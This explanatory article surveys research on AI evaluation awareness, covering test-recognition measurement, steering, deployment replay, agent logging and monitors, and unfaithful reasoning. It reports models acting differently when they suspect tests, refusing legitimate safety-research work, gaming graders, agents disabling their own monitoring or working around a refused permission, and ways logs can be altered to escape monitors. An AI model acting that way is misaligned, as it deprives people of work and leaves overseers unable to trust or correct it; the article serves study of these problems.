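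The mix of models in a collection can distort an AUROC even when the judge is no better or worse at recognising tests. A collection with many Claude sessions has lower deployment scores, which makes deployment sessions easier to separate from tests. Many Gemini sessions have the opposite effect. The ranking of judges can also change if researchers use different collections for different judges.

The effect might have arisen because people use different models for different work. To check, Li and colleagues cut each session down to the user's first message and the model's first reply, then repeated the judging with that reply replaced by one the judge had written. Opus 4.5's sessions still looked the most real with the original replies, but their tasks looked the most like tests once the replies were replaced. Most of the difference therefore came from how the models wrote, not from what users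 had asked.

The simplest remedy is to use deployment transcripts from the judge's own model family, but a new model may not have any yet. Li and colleagues propose a statistical adjustment for mixed collections. It groups deployment transcripts by model family and by whether they are chats or agentic sessions, then rescales each group's scores to resemble those of the judge's own family. Every score then moves a tenth of the way towards its rescaled value.

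For the six models with enough data to check, the adjustment raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07, bringing it closer to the result with same-family transcripts. Part of that gain may come from breaking ties. With only four or five questions, many transcripts have identical scores, and the adjustment changes only the deployment scores. A tie counts as half a point, so lowering the deployment score even slightly turns the tie into a full point. The AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89 reflect the choice of questions but not this adjustment.

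### Objections to asking

Asking a model about evaluations may prompt it to think of tests, an effect known as priming. Li and colleagues use AUROC partly to guard against this. If priming raised every score in the worked example by 0.2, up to the maximum of 1.0, the order would stay the same, so the AUROC would still be 0.83. But priming may affect ambiguous transcripts more than obvious ones. If it raised only the deployment scores of 0.6 and 0.4, the AUROC would fall to 6.5 / 9, or 0.72. Uneven priming can therefore make a model seem worse or better at recognising tests than it is.

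The method also relies on honest answers. A model that wanted to appear unaware could answer at random and get an AUROC near 0.5, the same as a model that could not tell the difference. If it consistently gave the wrong answer, its AUROC would fall far below 0.5, which would show that it could separate the two groups. Li and colleagues did not test for dishonesty, and they describe it as an open problem for the whole field.

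The researchers treat the result as an upper bound on recognition because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This is reasonable for spontaneous recognition, since an agent busy with a task may never consider the question. But the result is not an upper bound on the ability itself, because better questions raised some scores by up to 0.08 and further improvements might raise them more.

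Public transcripts are an imperfect substitute for a company's real traffic. People who publish their coding sessions may not be typical users, and real traffic may include automated requests that look nothing like a chat. Some labels are also debatable. Twenty of the deployment transcripts use prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people tried to draw out bad behaviour. A judge that calls one of these a test loses credit for an answer that many people would accept.

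None of these objections makes it likely that the models were just guessing, but they do make small differences between models hard to interpret. Li and colleagues warn that uncontrolled biases can be larger than the gaps between the models being compared.

### Looking inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can use a linear probe to look for a direction in these numbers that separates two kinds of text, in this case tests and real use, without asking the model anything.

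In August 2026, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built such probes for six open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They started with 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair were alike except that one suggested a real user and the other an evaluator. For each layer, they subtracted the activations for the evaluator version from those for the real-user version and averaged the 16 differences:

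v = average of (a_real − a_test)

The score of a new prompt is how far its activations, a, extend in this direction:

score = a · v / |v|

A higher probe score means that the prompt more closely resembles deployment, as measured by the probe. Heidari and colleagues tested the probes on 100 real chats and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say things they do not believe. In every model, the best layer separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.7. Heidari and colleagues used random directions as a control and conclude from it that the separation is not a general property of the activations.

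The control does not rule out that the probe responds to topic, style or length rather than to testing, since real chats and MASK prompts also differ in these ways. Heidari and colleagues consider this unlikely because the 16 pairs were matched in style and content, but they also cite a warning by Devbunova (2026) that a prompt's format can mislead such probes. Reporting the best layer also makes the results look stronger, since some layers did no better than chance.

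The same study measured how often models say they are being tested. It collected 3,000 responses to MASK prompts from each model and used GPT-5.4 to score them. At least 93.9% of every model's responses contained no sign of awareness. Most of the rest were weak or ambiguous, and clear cases made up no more than 0.2% of any model's responses. A model's internal signal on a prompt only weakly predicted whether it would mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 at every layer.

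That weak link is less surprising given that every prompt in this part of the study came from a test and almost every response scored zero, which left little variation for a correlation to pick up. The result does show that an evaluator who reads only what these models write would miss a difference in their activations. Heidari and colleagues also found that artificially strengthening the signal made some models mention tests more often, so the two are at least somewhat related.

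Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, that models' internal signal of being tested grows predictably with size across four model families. Larger models don't necessarily mention tests more often, however. Of the six models that Heidari and colleagues tested, the largest, with 49 billion parameters, mentioned tests least often.

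Training affects both the signal and spoken awareness. In two Olmo models whose developers published intermediate versions, the signal was already present after the initial training on general text, became clearer after the models learned from example responses, and then changed little. In the larger model, the share of responses with any sign of spoken awareness rose from 0.9% to 3.4% after the training on example responses, and reached 6.1% in the final reasoning version. Some of the rise to 3.4% may have come from longer responses, since the earliest version answered without writing out any reasoning.

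### How often models mention it

When companies release a model, they often report its spoken awareness in a safety document called a system card. For its September 2026 card on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had an investigator model probe the new model in about 4,100 sessions. Another model scored every transcript for speculation about being in a test and for several dozen other qualities. Many of the scenarios are deliberately unusual, so Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models.

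Reported levels of evaluation awareness have generally risen, but not with every release. Li and colleagues cite an increase from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research notes that Claude Opus 4.5 reached a similar level despite a different training procedure. *Evaluation Awareness* reports about 30% more remarks about being tested from Mythos Preview than from Opus 4.6. In June 2026, Anthropic found a significantly higher level in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, but Mythos 5.1 was in line with its predecessors.

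A model can remark more often that it is being tested without having become better at recognising tests. Anthropic attributed the increase in such remarks by Mythos Preview mostly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them, rather than to a large change in how it reasoned about testing. A model that refuses a strange request by remarking that it looks like a test will score higher on a count of these remarks than one that simply refuses.

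Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which researchers removed training examples that mentioned evaluations before a short training run, and the model's mentions of evaluations still increased. He expects the same increase for any developer that trains modern models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

Comparisons between companies are harder. Heidari and colleagues point out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 and Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro also document evaluation awareness, but that such reports use different metrics. They also mention that an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model talked so often about being in a test.

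A low rate of stated awareness would not be fully reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words. Mythos 5.1 controlled what it wrote in its reasoning better than most earlier Claude models did, which Anthropic regards as weak evidence that its reasoning may be harder to monitor.

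Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internal activity. In about 29% of audit transcripts for Mythos Preview, it found signs that the model privately considered that it might be in a test. The latest figure is 43%, for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critical review by cheema (2026), gives figures of 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

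The 29% and the 43% are not directly comparable because the newer measure has a stricter threshold. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviews each transcript, and a judge rates the evidence from 1 to 10. The 43% includes only transcripts rated 6 or higher, which requires evidence linking the model's awareness of the test to a specific choice it made. A transcript in which the model noticed the test but did not act on it would be rated lower, so Mythos 5.2 may have recognised a test in more than 43% of transcripts.

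## Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Recognising a test distorts the result only if it makes the model behave differently from how it would with a real user. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often the model recognises the test and how much its behaviour changes when it does. The change in behaviour is harder to measure, because it is difficult to alter whether a model believes it is being tested without altering anything else.

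According to Li and colleagues, a model that recognises a test of conduct may behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it assumes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

### Harmful requests that look unreal

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) gave three open-weight models 150 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair asked for the same thing, such as a forged academic transcript, but one named a real institution (Stanford University) and the other an obviously invented one (Test University). The models complied with the invented version 1.7 to 1.9 times as often. Part of this gap may be sensible, since a forged transcript from a nonexistent university can do little harm.

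To separate the effect of suspecting a test, Abdelnabi and Salem used steering, which alters a model's internal workings to strengthen or weaken a particular signal. They trained a probe to distinguish passages of reasoning that discussed being tested from passages that did not. This gave them a direction, m, associated with awareness of a test. They then found the 800 rows of the model's weights that pointed most nearly in that direction and adjusted each row, w:

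new w = w + αm

A positive α strengthens the signal and a negative α weakens it. The edits changed what the models wrote as intended. On one set of harmful prompts, QwQ-32B showed awareness of a test in 17.7% of responses before editing, 57.9% after the strengthening edit and 0.8% after the weakening edit. The table shows how often the models carried out the paired requests.

| Model | Awareness signal | Real institution | Invented institution |
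|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Unchanged | 36.2% | 69.7% |
| QwQ-32B | Weakened | 28.8% | 53.0% |
| QwQ-32B | Strengthened | 56.3% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Unchanged | 20.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Weakened | 41.8% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Strengthened | 22.2% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Unchanged | 12.0% | 20.8% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Weakened | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Strengthened | 27.5% | 40.2% |

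Strengthening the signal made all three models comply with harmful requests more often, although the change in Qwen3 was small. Weakening it made QwQ and Distill-Qwen comply less often, but doubled Qwen3's compliance with the requests that named real institutions. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that Qwen3 had been complying less because it treated the requests as a possible test.

Both edits raised Qwen3's compliance, which this explanation does not easily account for. If the edits had changed only the model's awareness, and awareness had a consistent effect, one should have raised compliance and the other lowered it. The weakening edits also used values of α up to five times as large, so they may have disturbed more of the model. On two other sets of harmful prompts, steering did not significantly change compliance, possibly because the model that graded the answers missed partial compliance.

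### Better conduct under suspicion

In other experiments, models behaved better when they suspected a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that models showed more covert harmful behaviour when researchers removed their awareness of the test, and less when researchers added it. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features related to testing, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

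The results may conflict because models suspect different kinds of test. A model has a reason to comply if it thinks the user is testing its ability to follow instructions, and a reason to refuse if it thinks the user is testing its boundaries. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* looked for both suspicions in Qwen3-32B's written reasoning. Compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when the model thought the test was about ability. Suppressing test awareness without distinguishing between the two kinds could therefore raise compliance on one benchmark and lower it on another.

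Developers have reported smaller effects in recent models. Anthropic found that evaluation awareness had "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Sonnet 5, even though the model's internal signals largely distinguished tests from real use. Awareness of the test appeared to influence a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, but those choices may have been harmless, and the figure does not measure how much more the model would have misbehaved if it had suspected nothing.

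### What else steering disturbs

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* that a steering direction may overlap with other things the model represents. If steering to weaken a model's awareness of tests also weakens its tendency to refuse, its behaviour will change even if its beliefs about the test had no influence on that behaviour.

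Researchers looked for neurons whose activity differed when a model was writing about being tested, and held those neurons at their average activity. Before this change, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. Holding 5,000 neurons reduced that to at most 1.4%. It also made QwQ-32B refuse fewer harmful requests.

Feng and colleagues checked whether QwQ refused less because it no longer thought it was being tested. They took questions on which the model had not mentioned a test either with or without the intervention, so a loss of such remarks could not have caused any drop in refusals. Holding 30,000 neurons still lowered refusals on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered them only to 54.5%.

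They then repeated the intervention while preserving the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. Let A be the normal refusal rate, B the rate with the neurons held, and C the rate with the neurons held but that contribution preserved. The total change is then:

B − A = (B − C) + (C − A)

The first part, B − C, is the direct effect on refusal and made up about half of the change (48–57%). Responses that had originally mentioned a test accounted for another 4–10%. The remaining 39–47% is an upper limit on the effect of awareness that the model never put into words, because it also includes any other internal disturbance. An evaluator who attributed the whole drop in refusals to awareness would have overstated its effect by a factor of about two or more.

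The estimate covers one model, and it depends on how researchers identify the direct contribution to refusal. A simpler method gave 35% in one case and 55% in another. A gentler intervention, holding only 1,000 neurons, had fewer side effects. On a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, it greatly reduced remarks about tests and left refusals almost unchanged.

Two studies of QwQ-32B found opposite effects from weakening its awareness of being tested. The model complied with harmful requests less often in Abdelnabi and Salem's study, but refused less often in Feng and colleagues' study. The studies used different tasks, measures and interventions, so neither gives a general figure for the effect of awareness on this model.

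Strong steering can also break a model. Heidari and colleagues raised scores for spoken awareness of being tested in three of the models they steered, by at most about 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale, depending on the model. But Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some settings. The researchers did not measure whether the models behaved more or less safely, so their experiment shows an effect only on what models say about tests.

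Researchers can check a steering method on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have the trait they want to study. They know how it behaves in deployment, so they can see whether steering restores that behaviour. According to Feng and colleagues, Hua and colleagues did this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). Steering made their model act more as it would in deployment, even when the prompt still contained a cue that it was being tested. But a habit that researchers have trained into a model may be easier to undo than one that developed on its own.

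*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to produce a marker whenever it perceived a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker and worked better than steering methods. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because an evaluator can test a deployed model.

A model can still behave differently in tests after its written remarks about being tested are removed. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in deployment. They then regenerated parts of one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. A 7.0% gap in type-hint use between tests and deployment remained, and the gap was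 65.3% in a smaller replication with another model.

### Reasoning about the judge

A model can reason about how it will be judged without deciding whether it is in a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story. For example, a model that has worked around a requirement may reason about whether hidden tests will catch the workaround.

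Metagaming became more common as OpenAI trained o3 to be more capable, before any safety training. It accompanied both good and bad behaviour. Between the end of this capability training and release, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples in a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Over the same period, in a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

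Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not yet know whether the first result means that the model has better motives or that it has learned not to write such thoughts down. They also point out that a model can misjudge what its evaluator wants. For example, it might correctly recognise a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, yet conclude that the evaluator rewards obedience.

Metagaming is rare in real use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT responses. But it can also cause problems outside tests, because a model that behaves well only because it expects monitoring could behave badly with a real customer if it believes nobody logs that customer's data.

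### How much recognition can hide

Even without knowing how recognition affects a model, an evaluator can work out how misleading a result could be. Let r be the share of tests that the model recognises. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is then:

overall rate = r × (rate in recognised tests) + (1 − r) × (rate in unrecognised tests)

If a model recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those, an overall misbehaviour rate of 1% means it misbehaves in 5% of the tests it does not recognise. In 1,000 tests, that would be ten cases among 200 unrecognised tests.

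This is the highest rate consistent with the result, because any misbehaviour in recognised tests would leave fewer cases for the others. At the opposite extreme, the model misbehaves only when it thinks the consequences are unreal, and its rate in unrecognised tests is zero. A measured rate of 1% is therefore compatible with anything from 0% to 5%. The upper limit rises quickly as recognition improves:

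| Share of tests recognised | Highest possible rate in unrecognised tests |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 95% | 20% |
| 99% | 100% |

The calculation works only if the evaluator knows how many of these particular tests the model recognised. An AUROC does not provide that number, and counting the tests the model said it recognised misses those it recognised without saying so, which makes the upper limit too low. The calculation also treats recognition as all or nothing, although a model may be only slightly suspicious. Chance adds uncertainty too, since with ten cases in 200 tests, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is roughly 2.4% to 9%.

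Applying the 5% to real use also assumes that the model treats real use like an unrecognised test and has similar opportunities to misbehave. Ordinary users seldom present the temptations that evaluators build into tests, so the rate in everyday use could be far lower. The tests that a model fails to recognise may also be the milder ones, in which case its rate under strong temptation could be higher than 5%.

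Finding no misbehaviour is also weaker evidence when the model recognises some of the tests. By the rule of three, 300 independent tests without misbehaviour give a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the misbehaviour rate. If the model recognised 240 of those tests and would never misbehave in a test it recognised, only the other 60 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the upper limit for that rate is about 5%.

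### AISI's tests for research sabotage

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage AI safety research. Each model worked as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, where a second model played the user and invented the tools' output. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the task, whether the work would change the tested model, and whether that model worked alone.

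They made the simulation more realistic by copying the tools and request patterns of Claude Code. To check how realistic it was, they ran everyday tasks from AISI's own use of Claude Code through it, then asked the Claude models to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were much better at identifying the sabotage scenarios, often because the work seemed unusually sensitive.

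Souly and colleagues distinguish awareness that comes from the environment, such as fake-looking tool output, from awareness that comes from the task. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the scenario. A better simulation cannot make an implausible task plausible, but this may matter less than it seems, because a model given the same sensitive work in a real company might also suspect a test. In that case, the simulation would still represent its behaviour fairly.

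The tests produced no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of runs, but people who read a sample of the flagged runs found only false alarms.

Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused the work instead, for example because the research would make models less inclined to preserve themselves. An open refusal is not sabotage, but it gives little evidence about whether the model would have sabotaged the task if it had accepted. Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help AISI's staff with their actual research, so the refusals are not just a reaction to tests.

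The finding of no sabotage is weaker if models behave better when they suspect a test. With reasoning on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of runs. If it would never commit sabotage in those runs, only the other 63.7% count as evidence, and the upper limit on its sabotage rate is about 1.6 times as high (1 / 0.637). The limit would be higher still if the model also recognised tests without mentioning them. But the models often mentioned a possible test and later treated the scenario as real, so some of those runs may still be informative.

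### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can also avoid artificial tasks by taking prompts from real use. OpenAI built a set of benchmarks this way, from prompts that had led its models to misbehave. It warns that error rates on these benchmarks do not represent average traffic, because it deliberately chose difficult cases.

Replaying an ordinary sample of conversations avoids this bias. Researchers at OpenAI proposed the method in 2025 and evaluated it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They cut off randomly chosen conversations after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next response. Automated graders check these responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of responses with each kind is the forecast. After release, the same graders check real traffic to test the forecast.

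OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%). It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional evaluations as tests.

Across the releases studied, the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least that factor between releases, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the categories that OpenAI's difficult prompts also cover, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

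For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model, because many rates barely changed. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system, and they expect to be able to reduce these differences.

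### Traces of the earlier model

A replayed conversation still contains the earlier model's replies. Li and colleagues tested whether regenerating more of the conversation would remove that model's influence. Six models each took conversations written by all six, regenerated up to nine of the most recent messages, and judged whether the result came from a test. Which model wrote the original conversation still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variance in their scores, and regenerating more messages did not steadily reduce this. The remaining early messages may be enough to preserve the original model's style.

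When a new model continues another model's conversation, it may find that conversation more or less like a test than one of its own. OpenAI's comparison of 5.4% with 5.1% could not have revealed this problem, because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations.

The effect on forecasts of misbehaviour may be modest within one company's models. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates when it continued its own conversations and when it continued those of GPT-5.2. The rates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5, and some of that could reflect changes in what users asked. The comparison did not include conversations from another company's model, which an outside evaluator might have to use.

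### Privacy and real side effects

The most realistic data is also the most private, so OpenAI replayed only conversations from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and it automatically removed identifying information first. The main study left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attachments, and traffic from Codex and the API, which developers use to build their own products. Its forecasts may therefore not apply to much of the work agents do.

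Outside evaluators usually lack such data. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, so public data gives outsiders a rough check on a developer's forecasts.

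Replaying a real coding session with an unreleased agent and working tools could also leak information or damage live systems, the same harms the evaluator wants to predict. Tests have already had real consequences. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

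OpenAI's solution is to have another model simulate the tools. In a study of about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, this simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A GPT-5.4 judge saw a real and a simulated continuation and was asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these resources. Read-only access prevents an agent from changing anything, but a query can still carry private information to an outside service.

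Realistic replay is also a poor way to find rare disasters. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. To look for rarer failures, evaluators still have to invent situations designed to provoke them, and a model is more likely to recognise an invented situation as a test.

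## Logs and monitors inside the system they watch

Evaluators mainly use records to learn what an agent did, in both invented test situations and real work. Those records are less reliable when the software that creates, stores or reads them runs inside the system it monitors.

### The path of a log record

Suppose an agent working in a container uploads a confidential file to an outside website. A recorder has to log the upload, storage has to keep the record, a reader such as a monitor has to identify the problem, and an alert has to reach someone who can act. If each of these four steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 81% of such uploads lead to such an alert (0.95⁴).

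The steps may not be independent if they share something with the agent.

| What the log or monitor shares with the agent | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Process | One crash stops the agent and the recorder together, and other code in the process can change a record before the recorder saves it |
| Container | The agent's tools can edit or delete log files, and any log that nobody has copied out disappears with the container |
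| Account | The agent's permissions may extend to stored logs or to the monitor's settings, even on another machine |
| Network | One outage can cut off the agent, the delivery of records and the alert |

Even a recorder that works perfectly may capture only part of an action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) considers an agent that appears to have sent the same payment instruction twice. The tool may have run twice, or one run may have produced two records. To tell which happened, an operator needs separate records of the request, the acknowledgement and the payment, which happens at the bank, outside the agent's environment.

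Most recorders run as part of the agent's software. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, 16 of which mainly concern how to produce logs. They name only four approaches that observe the agent from a boundary, such as its connection to a tool or to the operating system. Developers have a good reason to record from inside, because a recorder there can log which sub-agent acted and for which task. A recorder outside might log that a process opened a network connection, but not why.

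A recorder inside the system it monitors captures only the operations that its developers connected to it. It may log the command that started an upload program but miss what the program sent. It can also stop working while the agent keeps running. By default, *AgentEvolver* (2026), a system in which agents improve themselves by doing tasks, can report a recording problem and keep running in interactive use. This suits a user who wants the task finished, but an investigator may later find no record of the upload.

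According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite, whereas conventional operating systems restrict who may change their logs. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for agent counterparts to 116 operating-system mechanisms and found 65 missing, including an audit trail that the audited program cannot change. The agent writes its own audit log instead. Logs in the agent's workspace can also be lost by accident, for example, if an agent that runs out of disk space deletes old ones to make room.

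Losing the later part of a log can be especially damaging. In the reward-hacking cases that Zheng and colleagues collected, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run, after legitimate work. A log that stopped halfway would therefore miss the first attempt in at least half of these cases, and those runs would look honest.

The reader may not see the original record either, because agents log in different formats and software often converts the logs first. Wang and colleagues' survey describes a language-model converter that succeeded less often as the events became more varied. Another tool, Watson, infers the agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. This may help a person find a fault, but a reader could easily mistake the inferred reasoning for something the agent wrote.

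Even an unaltered transcript can mislead a monitor, because the agent writes much of it and might describe an unauthorized upload as a routine backup. The agent may also be able to change the monitor's settings or the connection that carries its alerts. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents had weakened their own safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

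### Testing transcripts against other records

Harnesses routinely save transcripts, so an evaluator who suspects cheating will often start with them. Zheng and colleagues tested whether records from the evaluation infrastructure make judgements about cheating more reliable. Their system, BenchShield, records events such as which files reached the grader and where the score came from. It checks these events against fixed rules and sends anything that needs interpretation to six language-model auditors, each given only part of the evidence.

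The researchers selected 60 tasks where inspecting the task beforehand could not show whether an agent had cheated. They planned three runs of each: the task's own reference solution, an honest attempt with a shortcut available, and a replay of a recorded exploit. Of these 180 runs, 36 were impossible to set up or start, leaving 144.

| Kind of run | Runs | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
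|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest attempt, shortcut available | 50 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Replayed exploit | 60 | 50 | 2 | 8 |
| All runs | 144 | 121 | 5 | 18 |

BenchShield gave a verdict on 126 of the 144 runs (87.5%), and 121 of those verdicts (96%) were correct. It gave no verdict on the other 18 because evidence was missing or contradictory. An evaluator who needs a verdict on every run would therefore get a correct one for 84% of them (121 of 144). The reference solutions were probably the easiest cases, but accuracy on the other two kinds of run was about 95% (87 of 92 verdicts).

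Zheng and colleagues also had a language model judge whether runs involved cheating, giving it only the task description, the transcript and the task's result. It was right 36% of the time. It missed 65% of the runs that involved cheating and wrongly flagged 62.5% of those that did not.

The extra records probably account for only part of the difference between 96% and 36%. The transcript test used a separate sample of runs from 26 tasks, and the model had to answer yes or no, whereas BenchShield could decline to answer. A score of 36% is also worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Missing information alone would normally push a detector towards chance, so something else may have misled the model, such as a different definition of cheating. Benchmarks disagree about whether a failed or abandoned exploit counts. In *EvilGenie*, a language-model judge was highly effective when the cheating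 was unambiguous, so the 36% score does not apply to all models that read transcripts.

BenchShield also relies partly on reports from the agent's client. The agent edits files and runs commands inside the container, where BenchShield's recorder can't observe them. BenchShield recovers these actions from the tool-call stream, the series of messages in which the client reports each tool call. It infers from each command's text which files and network addresses the command would use. If it can't interpret part of a command, it treats that part as unknown rather than safe.

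The tool-call stream contains the command that started a program but not everything the program then did. For example, it does not capture network connections that the program opens directly. If the client left out or altered a message, BenchShield would have no second record of that action to compare it with.

Code can also act after the agent's last recorded action. In one task, the agent had to write a program for grading mathematics answers. When the evaluator ran the program, the program looked up the verdict the evaluator expected and returned it. The agent's recorded actions were only ordinary edits to its own files, but an auditor identified the cheating by reading those edits. A complete log of the grading process might not have helped. In the robot task described earlier, the submitted program made the robot almost weightless. The agent's code was running inside the grader, so such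 a log would have listed the grader as the process that changed the robot.

### What a transcript can establish

A complete, unaltered transcript is good evidence of what an agent tried to do, but much weaker evidence of whether the attempt worked. In many of the cases Zheng and colleagues studied, the agent acted on a mistaken belief about the environment. For example, it expected the grader to use something in the workspace that the grader ignored. Labellers could tell whether these attempts had worked only because the grader's output and the score records had survived.

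*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) turns this into a rule for its detector, HackDetect. Before accepting a claim that cheating affected a score, HackDetect requires evidence of what the agent did, what it submitted and what the grader credited. It also rejects any claim that cites an event, file or line missing from the records. This check is useful when a language model generates the claims, because it can make mistakes about what a long transcript contains.

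Published logs may leave out the agent's instructions. *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a dataset of logs from agents that work on GitHub, includes a case in which a tool refused permission for a command and the agent found another way to publish its summary. The log does not contain the full prompt, so a reader can't tell from the log alone whether the agent was working around a restriction or using an alternative its instructions allowed.

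*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history can show that an agent sent a message without showing which request approved the recipient or which company policy permitted it. Such a log may be enough for a developer to fix a fault, but it is of limited use to a customer who wants to know why the agent shared their data.

### Reasoning that omits the reason

A model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer, so a transcript that seems to explain an agent's actions may omit its motives. Chen and colleagues reported in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) that reasoning models often used hints without mentioning them. More recent experiments have found the same problem and begun to show when it is worst.

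Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave eleven models difficult science questions that each model could normally answer. They placed a wrong answer in the metadata around the question and checked whether the model switched to it. They then subtracted the rate at which the model chose that answer anyway:

unacknowledged use = rate of following the hint without mentioning it − rate of choosing that answer with no hint

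The result was positive for every model, but it ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 points for GPT-5.5.

Unacknowledged use of hints mostly disappeared when the model had to do a calculation to work out which answer the hint pointed to. For GPT-5.5, it fell from 38 points to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these harder hints, but it almost always worked through the calculation openly. This is probably because a model has to write down a calculation that is too hard to do silently. The experiment can't rule out that models instead become less willing to follow a hint once they have to reason about it.

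The models also tended to write out calculations they could have done silently. This is encouraging for now, but Dhoot and colleagues warn that models could stop doing so if developers trained them against a monitor that reads their reasoning.

These results suggest that a model's written reasoning is better evidence about plans it has to work out than about choices it can make immediately. An agent that copies a leaked answer usually has to call a tool to get it, and the transcript will show that call. But if something the agent has read sways its judgement, there may be no separate action to record.

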